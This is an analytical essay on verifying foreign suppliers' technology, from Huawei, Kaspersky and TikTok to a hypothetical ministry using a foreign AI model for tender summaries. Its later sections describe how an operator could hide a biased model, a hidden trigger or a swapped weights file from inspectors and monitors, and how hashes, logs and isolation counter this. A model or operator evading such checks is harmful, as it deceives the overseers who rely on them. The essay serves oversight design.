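According to the reports for 2019 and 2020, NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. It attributed them to poor engineering. That judgement covers only the defects the centre found, so it doesn't rule out a deliberate back door in the products. A hostile state might not have needed one, since NCSC also warned that a range of attackers could exploit the ordinary flaws.

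### Did the centre fail?

There is a good case that it did. The government's strategy had always required that the code the centre read was the code in the networks, and after ten years the centre could show this for only eight builds. Meanwhile, the Board had given a reassurance that it later had to weaken. The centre could identify bad practice but could not make Huawei change it, as the rejected 2016 findings show. Even a complete match would not have ended the doubts. ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018) reports that GCHQ had said as early as 2013 that it was impossible to go through so much code and be sure of having found everything.

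NCSC took the opposite view and called the discoveries "an indication of the model working properly". Huawei's own laboratory had found the faults, and a board with a Huawei executive as deputy chair had agreed unanimously to publish them. The telephone companies learned which equipment to isolate or replace. The law firm Skadden argues in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) that clearing Beijing of blame may have hurt Huawei more, because the company could no longer dismiss its critics as politically motivated. Huawei tried to take credit for its openness. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei executive Guo Ping said the company was setting an example for its industry by letting others test its source code.

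Both sides are partly right. The centre worked well as a laboratory for finding flaws, and from 2018 the Board was honest about what the laboratory could not establish. But the centre mostly failed to verify that the code it inspected matched the code running in the network. That failure also helped Huawei, because a supplier whose builds never match has an excuse for any particular mismatch. An inspector who can't reproduce the binary can't tell careless engineering from deliberate substitution. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* describes the danger that Huawei could have shown reviewers a clean version and deployed one with a back door.

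The finding of limited assurance didn't oblige anyone to stop using the equipment, since the Board could only advise. British policy changed because the US tightened its sanctions in May 2020, when Huawei was already replacing American components. NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of the products, and in July it advised companies to stop buying them. The government also decided that companies must remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. A contract for an AI system should say what happens when the inspectors cannot establish a match. It would be sensible to treat failure to establish a match as a breach, because otherwise the operator has little reason to make matching easy.

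### Kaspersky and the problem of updates

A matched build verifies only one version of a product. This is a particular problem for antivirus software, which needs new descriptions of malicious programs, called signatures, at least daily. Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, faced the same suspicions as Huawei. In 2018 it began opening "transparency centres", starting in Zurich, where governments and business customers could read its source code and rebuild its products to compare them with the released versions.

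The US Commerce Department banned the software in June 2024 anyway. It acted under a supply-chain rule for technology from foreign adversaries, which applies to product sales even when no foreign investment is involved. However, the case began in August 2021 with a referral from the Justice Department's Foreign Investment Review Section, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Issues First Ever Ban on Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024).

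The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled the case, never mentions outside review of the code in the published reasoning of its *Final Determination*. It answered Kaspersky's proposals in more detail in an appendix it treats as confidential, so it would be wrong to cite the ban as a verdict on the transparency centres. But in the published reasoning, the Bureau describes several risks that even a thorough review of source code would not remove.

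First, updates can change the product after the review. The Bureau argued that Russia could compel Kaspersky to help it, which the company did not dispute, and could then insert malware by manipulating updates to the signatures or the source code. Kaspersky's engineers could also design weaknesses into the code that a reviewer might take for ordinary mistakes. Kaspersky replied that it had several safeguards against malicious code. The Bureau answered that the company would not have to insert any. Antivirus software can see everything on a computer, so Kaspersky could tell Russian hackers which machines had which weaknesses.

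Kaspersky could also hold back an update. If one American customer's signatures arrived a week late, that customer would be open to an attack that everyone else's software would stop. The customer's copy would still match the inspected version all week, so a correspondence test, which detects changes that shouldn't have been made, would miss the withheld update.

The ban therefore covered updates as well as sales. Kaspersky had to stop making new agreements with Americans on 20 July 2024 and stop updating existing customers' software on 29 September. The interval gave customers time to replace their antivirus software, which soon becomes useless without updates.

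The ministry has more freedom to delay updates. Suppose the company releases a new model every three weeks and an inspection takes four. If the ministry accepts each release at once, each version is replaced a week before its inspection ends, so officials never use one that has passed. If the ministry waits for each version to pass, and has enough inspectors to run overlapping inspections, officials always use an inspected version that is between four and seven weeks old. That delay would be reckless for virus signatures, but it is a minor drawback for a model that summarises tenders. Security flaws in the serving software may need faster repair, so the contract should let the company replace that software without also replacing the weights.

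### A fingerprint for the weights

Since weights need no compiling, the ministry can compare the files directly using a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint from a file of any size. One common function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Hashing the company's 140-gigabyte file takes a few minutes. If someone then changes one of the 70 billion weights by the smallest possible amount, the new hash will differ from the old one in about half of its bits.

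There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share one. The question is whether anybody can find them. A hash of 32 bytes has 256 bits, so the chance that a given altered file happens to match is

1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷.

A dishonest company has a somewhat easier task, because it makes both files. It can generate many clean versions and many biased ones and look for one of each with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a trillion trillion attempts per second, that would take about 11 million years. Unlike source code review, this check is sound, provided the function has no flaw that gives the company a shortcut. Researchers broke an older function, SHA-1, in 2017 by producing two different files with the same hash, so the contract should allow the parties to change functions.

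A hash also works as a commitment. In January the company gives the ministry the 32-byte hash and keeps the weights secret. If a dispute arises in June, the company must show an inspector a file that produces the same hash, and only the January file will. The hash doesn't reveal the weights in the meantime. A short text, such as a one-sentence hidden instruction, needs more care because the ministry could hash guesses until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing, then disclosing both in June.

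An operator may split the file, reorder the numbers or convert them to a format that runs faster on its chips, any of which changes the hash even if the answers stay the same. The conversion then has the same role as the compiler, so Huawei's experience suggests that the company should deposit the conversion program with the weights, and that the program should give the same output every time. Otherwise an inspector will have two files that differ everywhere and only the company's assurance that the differences are harmless.

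### Signing a model

Model signing combines hashes with a digital signature. The publisher signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its online catalogue since March 2025. Its article *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how software lists every file in a model with its hash, including the weights, the settings and the table used to divide text into tokens. NVIDIA then signs the list. A customer who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if any file has been altered.

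The signature protects a customer from someone who tampers with the files on their way from the publisher, but not from the publisher itself, which can sign a biased model. For the ministry, the signature is mainly useful as evidence in a dispute, because the company could hardly deny having supplied a file it had signed.

The list must also be complete, and hashes can't prove that it is. Suppose the company deposits a signed list covering the weights, the filters and the hidden instructions, then attaches a small fine-tuned add-on when the system starts. Nothing on the list has changed, including the 140-gigabyte weights file, so every hash still matches even though the model now favours different bidders.

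### Which file is answering?

Suppose the ministry asks the company each morning for the hash of the model it is running. The company can send back the 32 bytes from January's contract. A better request includes a fresh random number, which the company has to hash together with the weights. The company cannot know the answer in advance, so a correct reply shows that the file was available to someone that morning. But the company can keep the claimed file on a disk to answer these requests while using the compressed 35-gigabyte copy to answer the officials' questions.

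An inspector at the data centre can hash a file on a disk and confirm that it matches the deposited copy, but this doesn't show that the same file is answering the ministry's requests. The weights that produce the answers are in the chips' memory, and the inspector would have to rely on the company's own software to find out which file they were loaded from. The company can also change the file after the inspector leaves.

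The simplest solution is to take the job of loading the file away from the company, as TikTok's draft agreement did with ByteDance. The ministry or a trusted third party could check the hash, load the file on its own machines and control what else runs there. If the company won't allow that, the ministry needs evidence from the running system, such as a signed report from the chip about what it loaded, or some of the system's answers to check by recomputing them from the deposited weights.

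## Independent monitors and auditors

An inspector who checks a file and leaves can't know what the company does the next day. Investment reviews usually deal with this by appointing people who stay or can return at short notice. Their titles vary and are a poor guide to their powers. It is more useful to know who appoints and pays them, what they may see, and whom they report to.

TikTok's draft national security agreement, printed in the Supreme Court's appendix, provided for all the common kinds of independent overseer. A security director sits on the protected company's board but owes a duty to the government. A monitor is an outside firm that watches continuously. An auditor examines a defined set of questions, writes a report and leaves. A trusted third party, in this case Oracle, does some of the sensitive work so that the untrusted company doesn't handle it.

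| Role | Who appoints | What they may see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security director | Company nominates, government may object | Everything before the US subsidiary's board | The board, with a duty to the government |
| Monitor | Company nominates, government may object | The subsidiary's meetings, staff, records and systems | Government |
| Auditor | Company nominates when the government asks for an audit | Whatever the agreed audit plan covers | Government, monitor and the board's security committee |
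| Trusted third party | Company hires it with the government's consent | Source code, servers and data traffic | Government |

ByteDance or its subsidiaries would have paid for all of them, directly or indirectly. Letting the company nominate and pay its own overseers would have spared taxpayers the expense, but it could also have given the company influence over them, which several clauses in the draft were meant to limit. If the government rejected two proposed monitors, it could choose from a list of three. It could dismiss the monitor at any time, while the companies needed its consent to do so. They could not withhold payment in retaliation or ask to see the monitor's annual performance summary. However, a proposed monitor was automatically approved if the government didn't object within 30 days, so a busy agency could have ended up with the company's choice by default.

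### Independence, competence and access

A monitor is independent if the company can't punish it for an unwelcome report. This protection failed in one case on CFIUS's published list of penalties. A company's majority shareholders arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left the security director position vacant and the board's security committee defunct. As a result, nobody carried out the oversight that the agreement required. The company paid a penalty of $8.5 million in 2024.

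Even skilled and fairly independent monitors can lack the access they need. Security-cleared engineers at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain could read Huawei's source code, but for years the centre lacked the complete code and build environments needed to show that British networks were running the code the engineers had read.

The clearest case of monitors lacking competence comes from cloud maintenance rather than an investment review. In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on how Microsoft maintained cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Microsoft used engineers in China for some of this work, although the department's rules barred foreigners from handling its sensitive data. To comply, it had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", enter the commands the engineers sent. Many escorts had little programming experience, and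 some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that the escorts trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but couldn't really tell. A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would have no idea if a script with an innocent name did something harmful.

Microsoft replied that it trained the escorts and had other safeguards, including automated code review. Within days of the story, it stopped using engineers in China for the department's systems. The story did not identify an actual attack by this route. The escorts worked for the American side and handled every command, which is better access than almost any monitor could expect, but neither advantage helped them recognise a bad command.

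### The case against TikTok's monitors

The US government doubted that even competent and independent monitors could have policed TikTok. David Newman, the Justice Department official whose declaration is in the Supreme Court's appendix, gives several reasons, which fit together roughly like this:

1. TikTok's permitted and forbidden activities look the same from outside.
2. The code and data flows are too large for anyone to sift.
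3. Private monitors can't see ByteDance's contacts with the Chinese government.
4. The government would therefore have to trust ByteDance to keep the agreement.
5. The government doesn't trust ByteDance.

He concludes that the government was right to refuse. Christopher Simkins, TikTok's expert, replied to most of this in August 2024.

The claim about appearances can be made more precise. What a monitor learns from an observation depends on how much likelier that observation is if the company is cheating than if it is honest:

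odds of cheating afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability if cheating ÷ probability if honest).

Suppose a monitor starts with a 20% probability that the company is cheating, or odds of 1 to 4. If each promoted video is equally likely whether or not the company is cheating, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds are still 1 to 4 after a million videos. Now suppose staff must give a written reason for each promotion, and a cheating company is twice as likely as an honest one to give a vague reason. Five vague reasons, if independent, multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, which raises them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

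Simkins argues, in effect, that the draft would have moved the ratio away from 1, because TikTok's US subsidiary would have approved promotions and Oracle would have blocked any unauthorised data traffic. He is right about anything the parties can list in advance, because an unlisted transfer is a breach whatever its purpose. But the ratio may stay close to 1 when someone uses a listed activity for a forbidden purpose.

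Newman's claim also creates a problem for the government. According to the appeals court's opinion in the Supreme Court's appendix, the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court suggested that this might only reflect the limits of what the government could monitor. That is a fair point, but if breaches really are undetectable, no evidence can count for or against the company, and people can judge it only by how much they trusted it to begin with.

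Newman writes that the volume of monitoring would take far more resources than the government and Oracle had. Simkins replies that most of the burden would fall on outside firms (Oracle, the monitor, the source code inspector and two kinds of auditor), which the companies would pay. This largely answers the objection about money, but extra firms help only if they look at different evidence. If five firms each miss a certain breach half the time, and their chances are independent, all five miss it only 3% of the time. But if they all rely on the same incomplete log, they miss it together, half the time.

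Simkins adds that it would be surprising for Oracle to promise controls it thought it couldn't deliver. This argument is weaker, because Oracle stood to gain a large contract. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) notes that Oracle and TikTok had together spent several years and billions of dollars on protecting American users' data.

The point about Beijing is stronger. Newman cites Chinese laws that require companies to help with security work and forbid them to reveal it. The draft let US officials inspect premises in the United States on one day's notice, but not ByteDance's offices in China. The monitor could demand any information it thought necessary, but would have to rely on ByteDance to supply it. Another clause bound the companies "regardless of impossibility or foreign compulsion". This made them liable if Beijing ordered a breach,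 but gave nobody a way to find out about the order.

The FBI has investigative powers that a private monitor lacks. However, Kevin Vorndran, then head of its Counterintelligence Division, states in the same Supreme Court volume that the Bureau has no agents or analysts devoted to monitoring these agreements. It would also need enough information about a possible violation to decide whether to open an investigation. That information would have to come from agencies that relied largely on the monitors, who can't see the contacts with Beijing.

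Simkins doesn't claim they could. He relies again on closing the routes to harm, so that nobody could carry out an order from Beijing. This is his best argument, and it applies well beyond TikTok. Its weakness is that ByteDance's engineers in China would still have written the software, so a great deal depends on the code review.

It also exposes a gap in Newman's reasoning. He describes companies under these agreements as the day-to-day "gatekeepers" of whatever the government wants to protect, and infers that the government must trust them. Under the draft, though, Oracle would have done much of the gatekeeping. Simkins complains that Newman never explains why the government couldn't rely on Oracle, but Newman does give part of an answer when he says that Oracle couldn't tell good data transfers from bad ones. His conclusion about trust therefore holds only if the earlier claims about appearances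 and volume hold.

Newman cites ByteDance's conduct, as well as Chinese law, as evidence that trust was absent. ByteDance reportedly dismissed four of its internal auditors in 2022 for improperly tracking journalists. Employees had also sent restricted data about American users through Lark, an office messaging system that ran on servers in China. Simkins replies, correctly, that no agreement was in force at the time, but a government may still reasonably consider this conduct when deciding whether to sign one. He also says that the United States has used independent directors in scores of cases where it had negative intelligence about the foreign parent's intentions. If so, distrust hasn't always ruled out an agreement, but his claim is hard to check because those cases are confidential.

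On balance, the government had good grounds for thinking that monitors would miss disguised misuse of permitted tools, but its argument that they would miss everything else was much weaker.

### The power to suspend

TikTok responded to doubts about enforcement by saying that the government would have a "kill switch". The draft listed twelve events that would require the companies and Oracle to cut off American users within three days. They could restore the service only with the government's written consent.

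Newman objects that most of the twelve grounds for stopping the service were obvious failures, such as not paying Oracle or denying it access to the code. Officials could not stop the service merely because intelligence agencies thought it dangerous, and ByteDance could go to court at each step. Simkins points out that the list also included running unreviewed code and failing to control access to protected data. Both are right, but the list did not cover the government's main fear about content, which was that properly reviewed software would be used for a forbidden purpose.

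A longer list would still leave the problem of timing. Under the draft, anyone responsible for reporting a violation had one day to do so, and the companies then had three days to act. A breach that a monitor notices at once therefore lasts about four days. If nobody notices it for six months, it lasts about six months, and a faster switch would barely shorten it. A burst of propaganda in the last two days before an election would be over before the deadline even with perfect monitoring.

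The ministry that uses a foreign company's model to summarise tenders could suspend it more easily than the government could cut off 170 million people, because officials can read the bids themselves for a week or use another supplier's model. But one slanted comparison may decide a contract, and suspending the service afterwards doesn't undo the decision. The ministry would do better to delay each award for as long as the monitor needs to examine the records behind the comparison, say, two days.

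### A dispute of judgment

In the appeals court, TikTok argued that the draft was a less drastic alternative to a forced sale, and that the judges at least needed to settle the factual disputes about it. In December 2024 the court disagreed. It found that the two sides agreed on the terms for the code review, the subsidiary's independence, the kill switch and the anonymizing of data, but not on whether those terms were enough. The court called this kind of disagreement "a dispute of judgment not of fact". On the code review, for instance, the government accepted that Oracle would have 180 days and could use standard methods, but doubted that this was enough.

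The court added that it would have reached the same result even if it had resolved every supposed factual dispute in TikTok's favour, because courts should not replace the government's assessment of a national security risk with their own. So the ruling did not establish that the monitors would have failed. Simkins had also been responding to declarations whose classified passages he couldn't read.

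The case is also a poor guide for other customers because the court asked whether the draft would have served the government's aims as well, or almost as well, as a sale. A ministry that can't force its supplier to sell has to compare monitoring with switching suppliers or doing without the service, and imperfect monitoring may look better against those options.

Nobody signed the draft agreement, so TikTok is a case of a government refusing monitors. It doesn't show how the monitors would have performed.

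### The record of agreements in force

Better evidence should come from the agreements companies did sign, but confidentiality hides most of it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, got a closer look than most outsiders. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) reports that the number of active agreements and conditions rose roughly fourfold in the decade to 2022. CFIUS agencies had no shared, documented process for deciding when to act on a violation or which old agreements still mattered. Officials said the lack of a process for violations had made it hard to respond to some of them. Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff, but based this on an estimate instead of an assessment of what it needed. Officials at other agencies said their staffing levels affected their monitoring. Treasury accepted all five of GAO's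 recommendations, and Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) describes the Committee as adding staff.

Fenwick's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Oversight and Monitoring Remain Active Despite Decrease* reports 43 site visits in 2023 and 79 in 2024. The number fell to 40 in 2025. On a visit, officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records and systems, and test the controls on who can enter a building or log in to a computer. At the end of 2024 the Committee was monitoring 242 agreements and conditions, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, so at most a third of them got a visit that year.

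CFIUS rarely imposed penalties until recently. Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report* counts four in 2023 and two in the Committee's nearly 50 years before that. CFIUS lists the following penalties for breaking conditions, by the year it imposed or settled them.

| Year | Penalty | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1 million | Repeated breaches, including missing security policies and inadequate reports |
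| 2019 | $750,000 | Failure to restrict and monitor access to protected data |
| 2023 | $100,000 and $200,000 | Two foreign investors missed deadlines to sell their stakes |
| 2023 | $990,000 | A website twice lacked a required statement about foreign ownership |
| 2024 | $8.5 million | Removal of the independent directors |
| 2024 | $18 million | Sensitive assets did not go to the protected subsidiary as agreed |
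| 2024 | $60 million | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data, and reported some of it late |

A ninth penalty, of $1.25 million, was for a filing that contained forged documents and signatures. As of July 2026, the list had no entries after 2024.

Most of these breaches are easy to recognise once someone looks, such as a statement missing from a website, a missed deadline or an empty board seat. None of the descriptions involves staff using a permitted tool for a secret purpose, which is what the government feared at TikTok. Companies may not have done this, or monitors may have missed it, and a list of detected breaches can't be used to tell which. The list is evidence that monitoring catches open failures, but almost no evidence about whether it catches hidden ones.

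T-Mobile's penalty is the largest CFIUS has imposed and accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The company, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed its agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that the unauthorised access took place between August 2020 and June 2021, and that late reporting delayed its efforts to investigate and limit the harm. In Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024), T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. It said that the data never left the law enforcement community and that it reported the matter "in a timely manner", which CFIUS disputes.

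Nobody has suggested that T-Mobile was trying to deceive the government, yet about three years passed between the last incident and the public announcement of the penalty. The fine equaled roughly six and a half hours of T-Mobile's 2024 revenue, which was around $81 billion. The publicity may have been a stronger deterrent. BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024) reports that CFIUS broke with its past practice by naming the company. For lesser violations, CFIUS may send only a letter recording the breach, as it did when a company violated an order by transferring assets to a foreign-controlled firm.

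US policy has since turned against long-term monitoring. A presidential memorandum of February 2025, the America First Investment Policy, established the preference for one-off actions and said the government would stop using complex, open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries. The fall in the share of cases with conditions began in 2024, so Dechert warns against attributing it to the memorandum. Forced sales fit the new approach better, and a court can easily establish whether a sale has happened. In February 2026 the Justice Department sued to make the Chinese company Suirui sell its interest in Jupiter Systems, as a presidential order required. The department described this as the first suit of its kind in a federal district court.

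### Watching an AI operator

Suppose the ministry's officials send the company's model 20,000 questions a day, while the company's engineers make only 15 changes a day to the hidden instructions, filters, routing rules and sampling settings, and load new weights every three weeks. No monitor could read all the answers carefully, and a slanted summary often looks like an honest one anyway, but one or two people can examine 15 changes. The monitor should therefore check changes at the point where they enter the system, which is an AI service's closest equivalent to the gate in Newman's example of the guarded facility.

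The monitor needs to see the full text of every new instruction and rule, the hash of every weights file and add-on, and the names of whoever made and approved each change. It also needs to know which accounts can alter the system, including the emergency accounts that engineers use when something breaks. A summary from the company is no substitute, because the company decides what to leave out.

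The monitor needs to be able to tell if the operator later alters the log. A simple way is to compute a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it, and have the monitor keep a copy of the latest hash every evening. If the operator rewrites Tuesday's entry on Friday, the hashes from Tuesday onwards change and no longer match the monitor's copies. This reveals edits to the log, but not changes to the AI system that nobody logged. To catch those, the ministry or a trusted third party would have to run the system through which all changes are made, and make sure that they can't be made any other way.

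Understanding the entries takes knowledge of both machine learning and procurement. A machine-learning engineer can work out that a routing rule sends the ministry's test account to a different model, but it may take a procurement specialist to recognise a disguised preference for certain bidders. A monitor with neither kind of knowledge would be in the position of Microsoft's escorts. Neither specialist can judge a new weights file by reading it, so they would have to test it.

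The ministry can measure some of this competence instead of relying on the monitor's qualifications. TikTok's draft let the monitor stage mock attacks on the company. The ministry could test the monitor in a similar way by having someone plant harmful changes without warning. If the monitor catches all 20 planted changes, the ministry can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar changes, because a monitor with a lower rate would catch all 20 less than 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). The 86% doesn't apply to kinds of changes that the ministry didn't think of planting, and a state-backed operator will look for one of those.

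To keep the monitor independent, the ministry should choose it and have the company pay each year's fees into escrow in advance. The ministry should see the monitor's reports before the company does, and the ministry's silence should never count as approval.

All of this assumes the monitor can get to the machines and the people who operate them. If the company's servers are in one country and its engineers log in from another, even a monitor with every power the ministry can grant may have no right to enter either place.

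## Keeping data and machines in the country

Localisation rules are meant to solve that problem by keeping data, machines or staff where the customer's government has the power to enter and search. But a promise to keep a system "in the country" can mean that the company stores the data there, that only people there can reach the data, that the computation happens there, or that only people there can change the software. A system can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other three, as the ministry's tender summaries show.

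| What stays in the country | How everything else can still be abroad |
|---|---|
| Storage | Officials' questions sit on a domestic disk, but engineers abroad can read them, chips abroad compute the answers and a team abroad updates the system |
| Access | Only vetted domestic staff can read the questions, but the disks, the chips and the team that updates the system are abroad |
| Computation | Domestic chips compute every answer, but the system sends its records to a foreign office, whose staff can read them and change the software |
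| Control of the software | A domestic team approves every change, but the disks and chips are in a rented foreign data centre, whose staff can read what is on them |

Control of the software matters most because the software determines where files go and who can open them. Whoever can change it can usually undo the other restrictions. For example, storing data on a domestic disk offers little protection if a foreign team can update the program that writes to it.

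### TikTok's data in Oracle's cloud

TikTok's draft national security agreement covered data storage and access, as well as keeping the recommendation engine and software deployment in American hands. According to the declarations in the Supreme Court's appendix, Oracle would store Americans' "protected data" in its US cloud, TikTok's US subsidiary would control access to it, and TikTok would delete the copies it held overseas.

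TikTok built much of this without a signed agreement and called it Project Texas. *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) describes a briefing in which two of the subsidiary's managers said that, by May 2024, every American user was connecting to a version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's environment. Oracle monitored the data going in and out, and could stop all of it. However, TikTok had not finished deleting older data from foreign servers or building a planned layer of monitoring software around the app. Perault relied entirely on TikTok's account, and TikTok helped fund the research centre he directed, so his article is better evidence of what TikTok said it had built than of how well it worked.

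A global social network can't keep all its data in one country. For people in Brazil to watch an American's video, the video has to leave the United States, and if its maker later deletes it, the instruction to remove it has to leave too. The draft therefore let public data and a category called "excepted data" leave the country. It also let ByteDance receive protected data in certain situations, under rules called Limited Access Protocols.

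David Newman, the Justice Department official, thought these exemptions defeated the purpose. He said the information regularly going to China would include data on creators, engineering, business performance and online shopping. He also said users could choose to have their data treated as excepted, which he called "a large loophole".

Christopher Simkins, TikTok's expert, replies that the draft prohibited protected data from going to China even with the names removed. He says that excepted data was a narrow list that needed the government's consent, that users had no general power to opt in, and that the business figures would be totals and averages with no identifiers. His argument about the wording seems stronger than Newman's, since he cites clauses for these points and Newman's paragraph on the data flows cites none.

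Even a narrow list can reveal a lot. Excepted data could include hashed usernames and phone numbers, which TikTok needed to direct Americans to the US version. Simkins says that reversing such a hash is exceptionally difficult without the cryptographic key. If the hashes used no secret key, anyone computing a billion hashes per second could hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in 10 seconds and find the match. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this, but only if ByteDance doesn't have the key. If ByteDance's own servers had to recognise American numbers, they would need either the key or a service that applied it for them.

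The two men also disagree about the Limited Access Protocols. Newman lists many situations in which the protocols would give ByteDance protected data, including fraud, terrorism, threats to employees, foreign influence campaigns and lawsuits, and concludes that nobody could have ensured that ByteDance used the access only for legitimate purposes. Simkins answers that ByteDance could not have collected the data itself. The US subsidiary would have released it case by case, under written rules that the government had to approve.

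That would have improved on open access by making the releases few enough to examine. But nobody can monitor from the United States what a recipient in Beijing does with a file. Approval before release is therefore the last effective check, and it works only if the reviewer can recognise a false reason for the request.

### What went through Lark

Newman's most concrete evidence about data leaving the country is that employees sent restricted data about Americans through Lark, ByteDance's office messaging system. He cites reports of voluntary interviews in which people who knew TikTok's operations said that employees had shared significant amounts of this data to deal with operational problems, and that ByteDance employees in China could access it on servers in China. Lark also contained search tools built by engineers in China, one of which could collect user information in bulk based on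 the views people expressed on subjects such as abortion, gun control and religion.

Newman dates the sharing only to "various points in time". He says the search tools existed at least as of 2022, and that TikTok began a project to find and remove the data in or around that year. The US subsidiary dates from May 2022, and TikTok said in January 2023 that Oracle's cloud already held all its American user data. The public version of Newman's declaration doesn't clearly show restricted data passing through Lark after that.

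Some of his evidence dates from after the subsidiary was created. He cites Forbes reporting that ByteDance employees were still misusing American data, and he understood in July 2024 that audits of the subsidiary were still taking place in China. But the controls were incomplete at the time, so none of this evidence tests the full design.

Simkins argues that past misuse is irrelevant because what matters is whether misuse would be possible once the agreement was fully implemented. That is the right test of a design, but the Lark episode also points to a route that the design had to close. Employees with legitimate access copied data into a chat while fixing something. ByteDance's negotiators expected the subsidiary's staff to keep using Lark, so Oracle would have had to monitor office messages as well as databases. At the ministry's supplier, an engineer could expose data in the same way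 by pasting an official's question into a fault report that colleagues abroad can read.

### Project Clover and the Irish fine

In 2023, TikTok began a similar programme for Europe called Project Clover. It put European users' data in a protected "enclave", with new data centres in Ireland and Norway, and hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company, to check the controls and monitor the data flows.

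Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of TikTok under EU privacy law because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million: €485 million for unlawfully transferring data to China and €45 million for failing to tell users about the transfers properly. Employees in China had remotely read data that TikTok stored in Singapore and the United States. Under EU law, letting someone abroad read data can count as transferring it, even if the file never moves. The Commission found that TikTok had not shown that the data would be protected in China to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. It gave TikTok six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

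TikTok said it would appeal. It objected that the decision covered a period ending in May 2023, before Project Clover's safeguards were in place, and said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. The objection about dates is fair, so the fine is not a verdict on Project Clover. Its denial is weaker evidence, because the Chinese laws Newman cites forbid companies from revealing such requests.

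TikTok made another disclosure in April 2025, after the controls had begun. During the inquiry, it had told the Commission that it did not store European users' data in China. It now admitted that this was wrong, and that in February it had discovered that a limited amount had been on servers there. TikTok said that it had deleted the data and that Clover's monitoring had uncovered the problem. The Commission opened a second inquiry in July 2025, into the storage itself.

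If TikTok's account is accurate, the new monitoring was more reliable than the company's earlier assurances. But the regulator learned of the mistake from TikTok, so it depended on the company's willingness to look for problems and report them. An operator that wanted to deceive the regulator could have deleted the data and said nothing.

### Machines in the ministry's building

The ministry can keep more of its data and machines in the country than a social network can, because nobody abroad needs to see its tender summaries. Suppose its own staff run the model on machines in its own building. The company delivers the 140-gigabyte weights file and the serving software, but its engineers cannot log in to the machines.

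Keeping the machines in the country gives the ministry physical access to them. Its staff can check and load the file and see what else is plugged in. They can also stop the company from tampering with the chips, which makes a chip's signed reports about its software more believable. The monitor's job becomes easier too, because the ministry's own staff must now make the 15 daily changes to instructions, filters and settings.

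The ministry also gets the network logs, which record when a machine sent data, where to and how much. It can learn less about the content from them, because the software may encrypt what it sends. Limiting the volume helps protect the company's weights, but not the officials' questions. If the ministry lets only 100 megabytes leave each day, smuggling out the weights would take almost four years. But 20,000 questions a day, at 2 kilobytes each, come to only 40 megabytes and would fit under the limit. To keep the questions private, the ministry should give the machines no outside connection. The company then can't train on what officials type unless somebody carries the records out of the building.

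Disconnecting the machines is also a simple way to rule out a distant server. If the model still answers with the network cable unplugged, and the machines have no wireless link, the answers are coming from machines in the room, although a compressed copy could still be running there in place of the full model. In an emergency the ministry can switch everything off within seconds, whereas TikTok's draft allowed three days.

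To stop the ministry from copying its weights, the company may ask for locked cabinets or for a trusted third party to run the machines. A domestic data centre run by the company would be a weaker compromise. Inspectors could enter and a court could order a shutdown, but the company's staff would control the software between inspections.

Even strict security around the room doesn't show the ministry what the model was trained to do before it arrived. If the company trained it to prefer bidders from its home country, it will do so just as much when disconnected from the network. A hidden trigger would also still work, and an outsider could activate it by putting the right phrase in a tender document.

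### Can a supplier change a model it has delivered?

American courts considered this question in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

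Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the technical reasons in a memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also said it could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied that it had no such access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an Anthropic executive stated that the company only supplied the model and could not alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts once it was in use. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. The company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving it.

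The California court set aside one of the designations on 27 August. It found that the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left the government's distrust of Anthropic, which the court thought was mainly a reaction to the company's public criticism. The technical account came from an Anthropic employee, so it isn't an independent inspection. But the government offered no evidence against it, relied on its description of the testing, and did not claim that its own audit had found wrongdoing.

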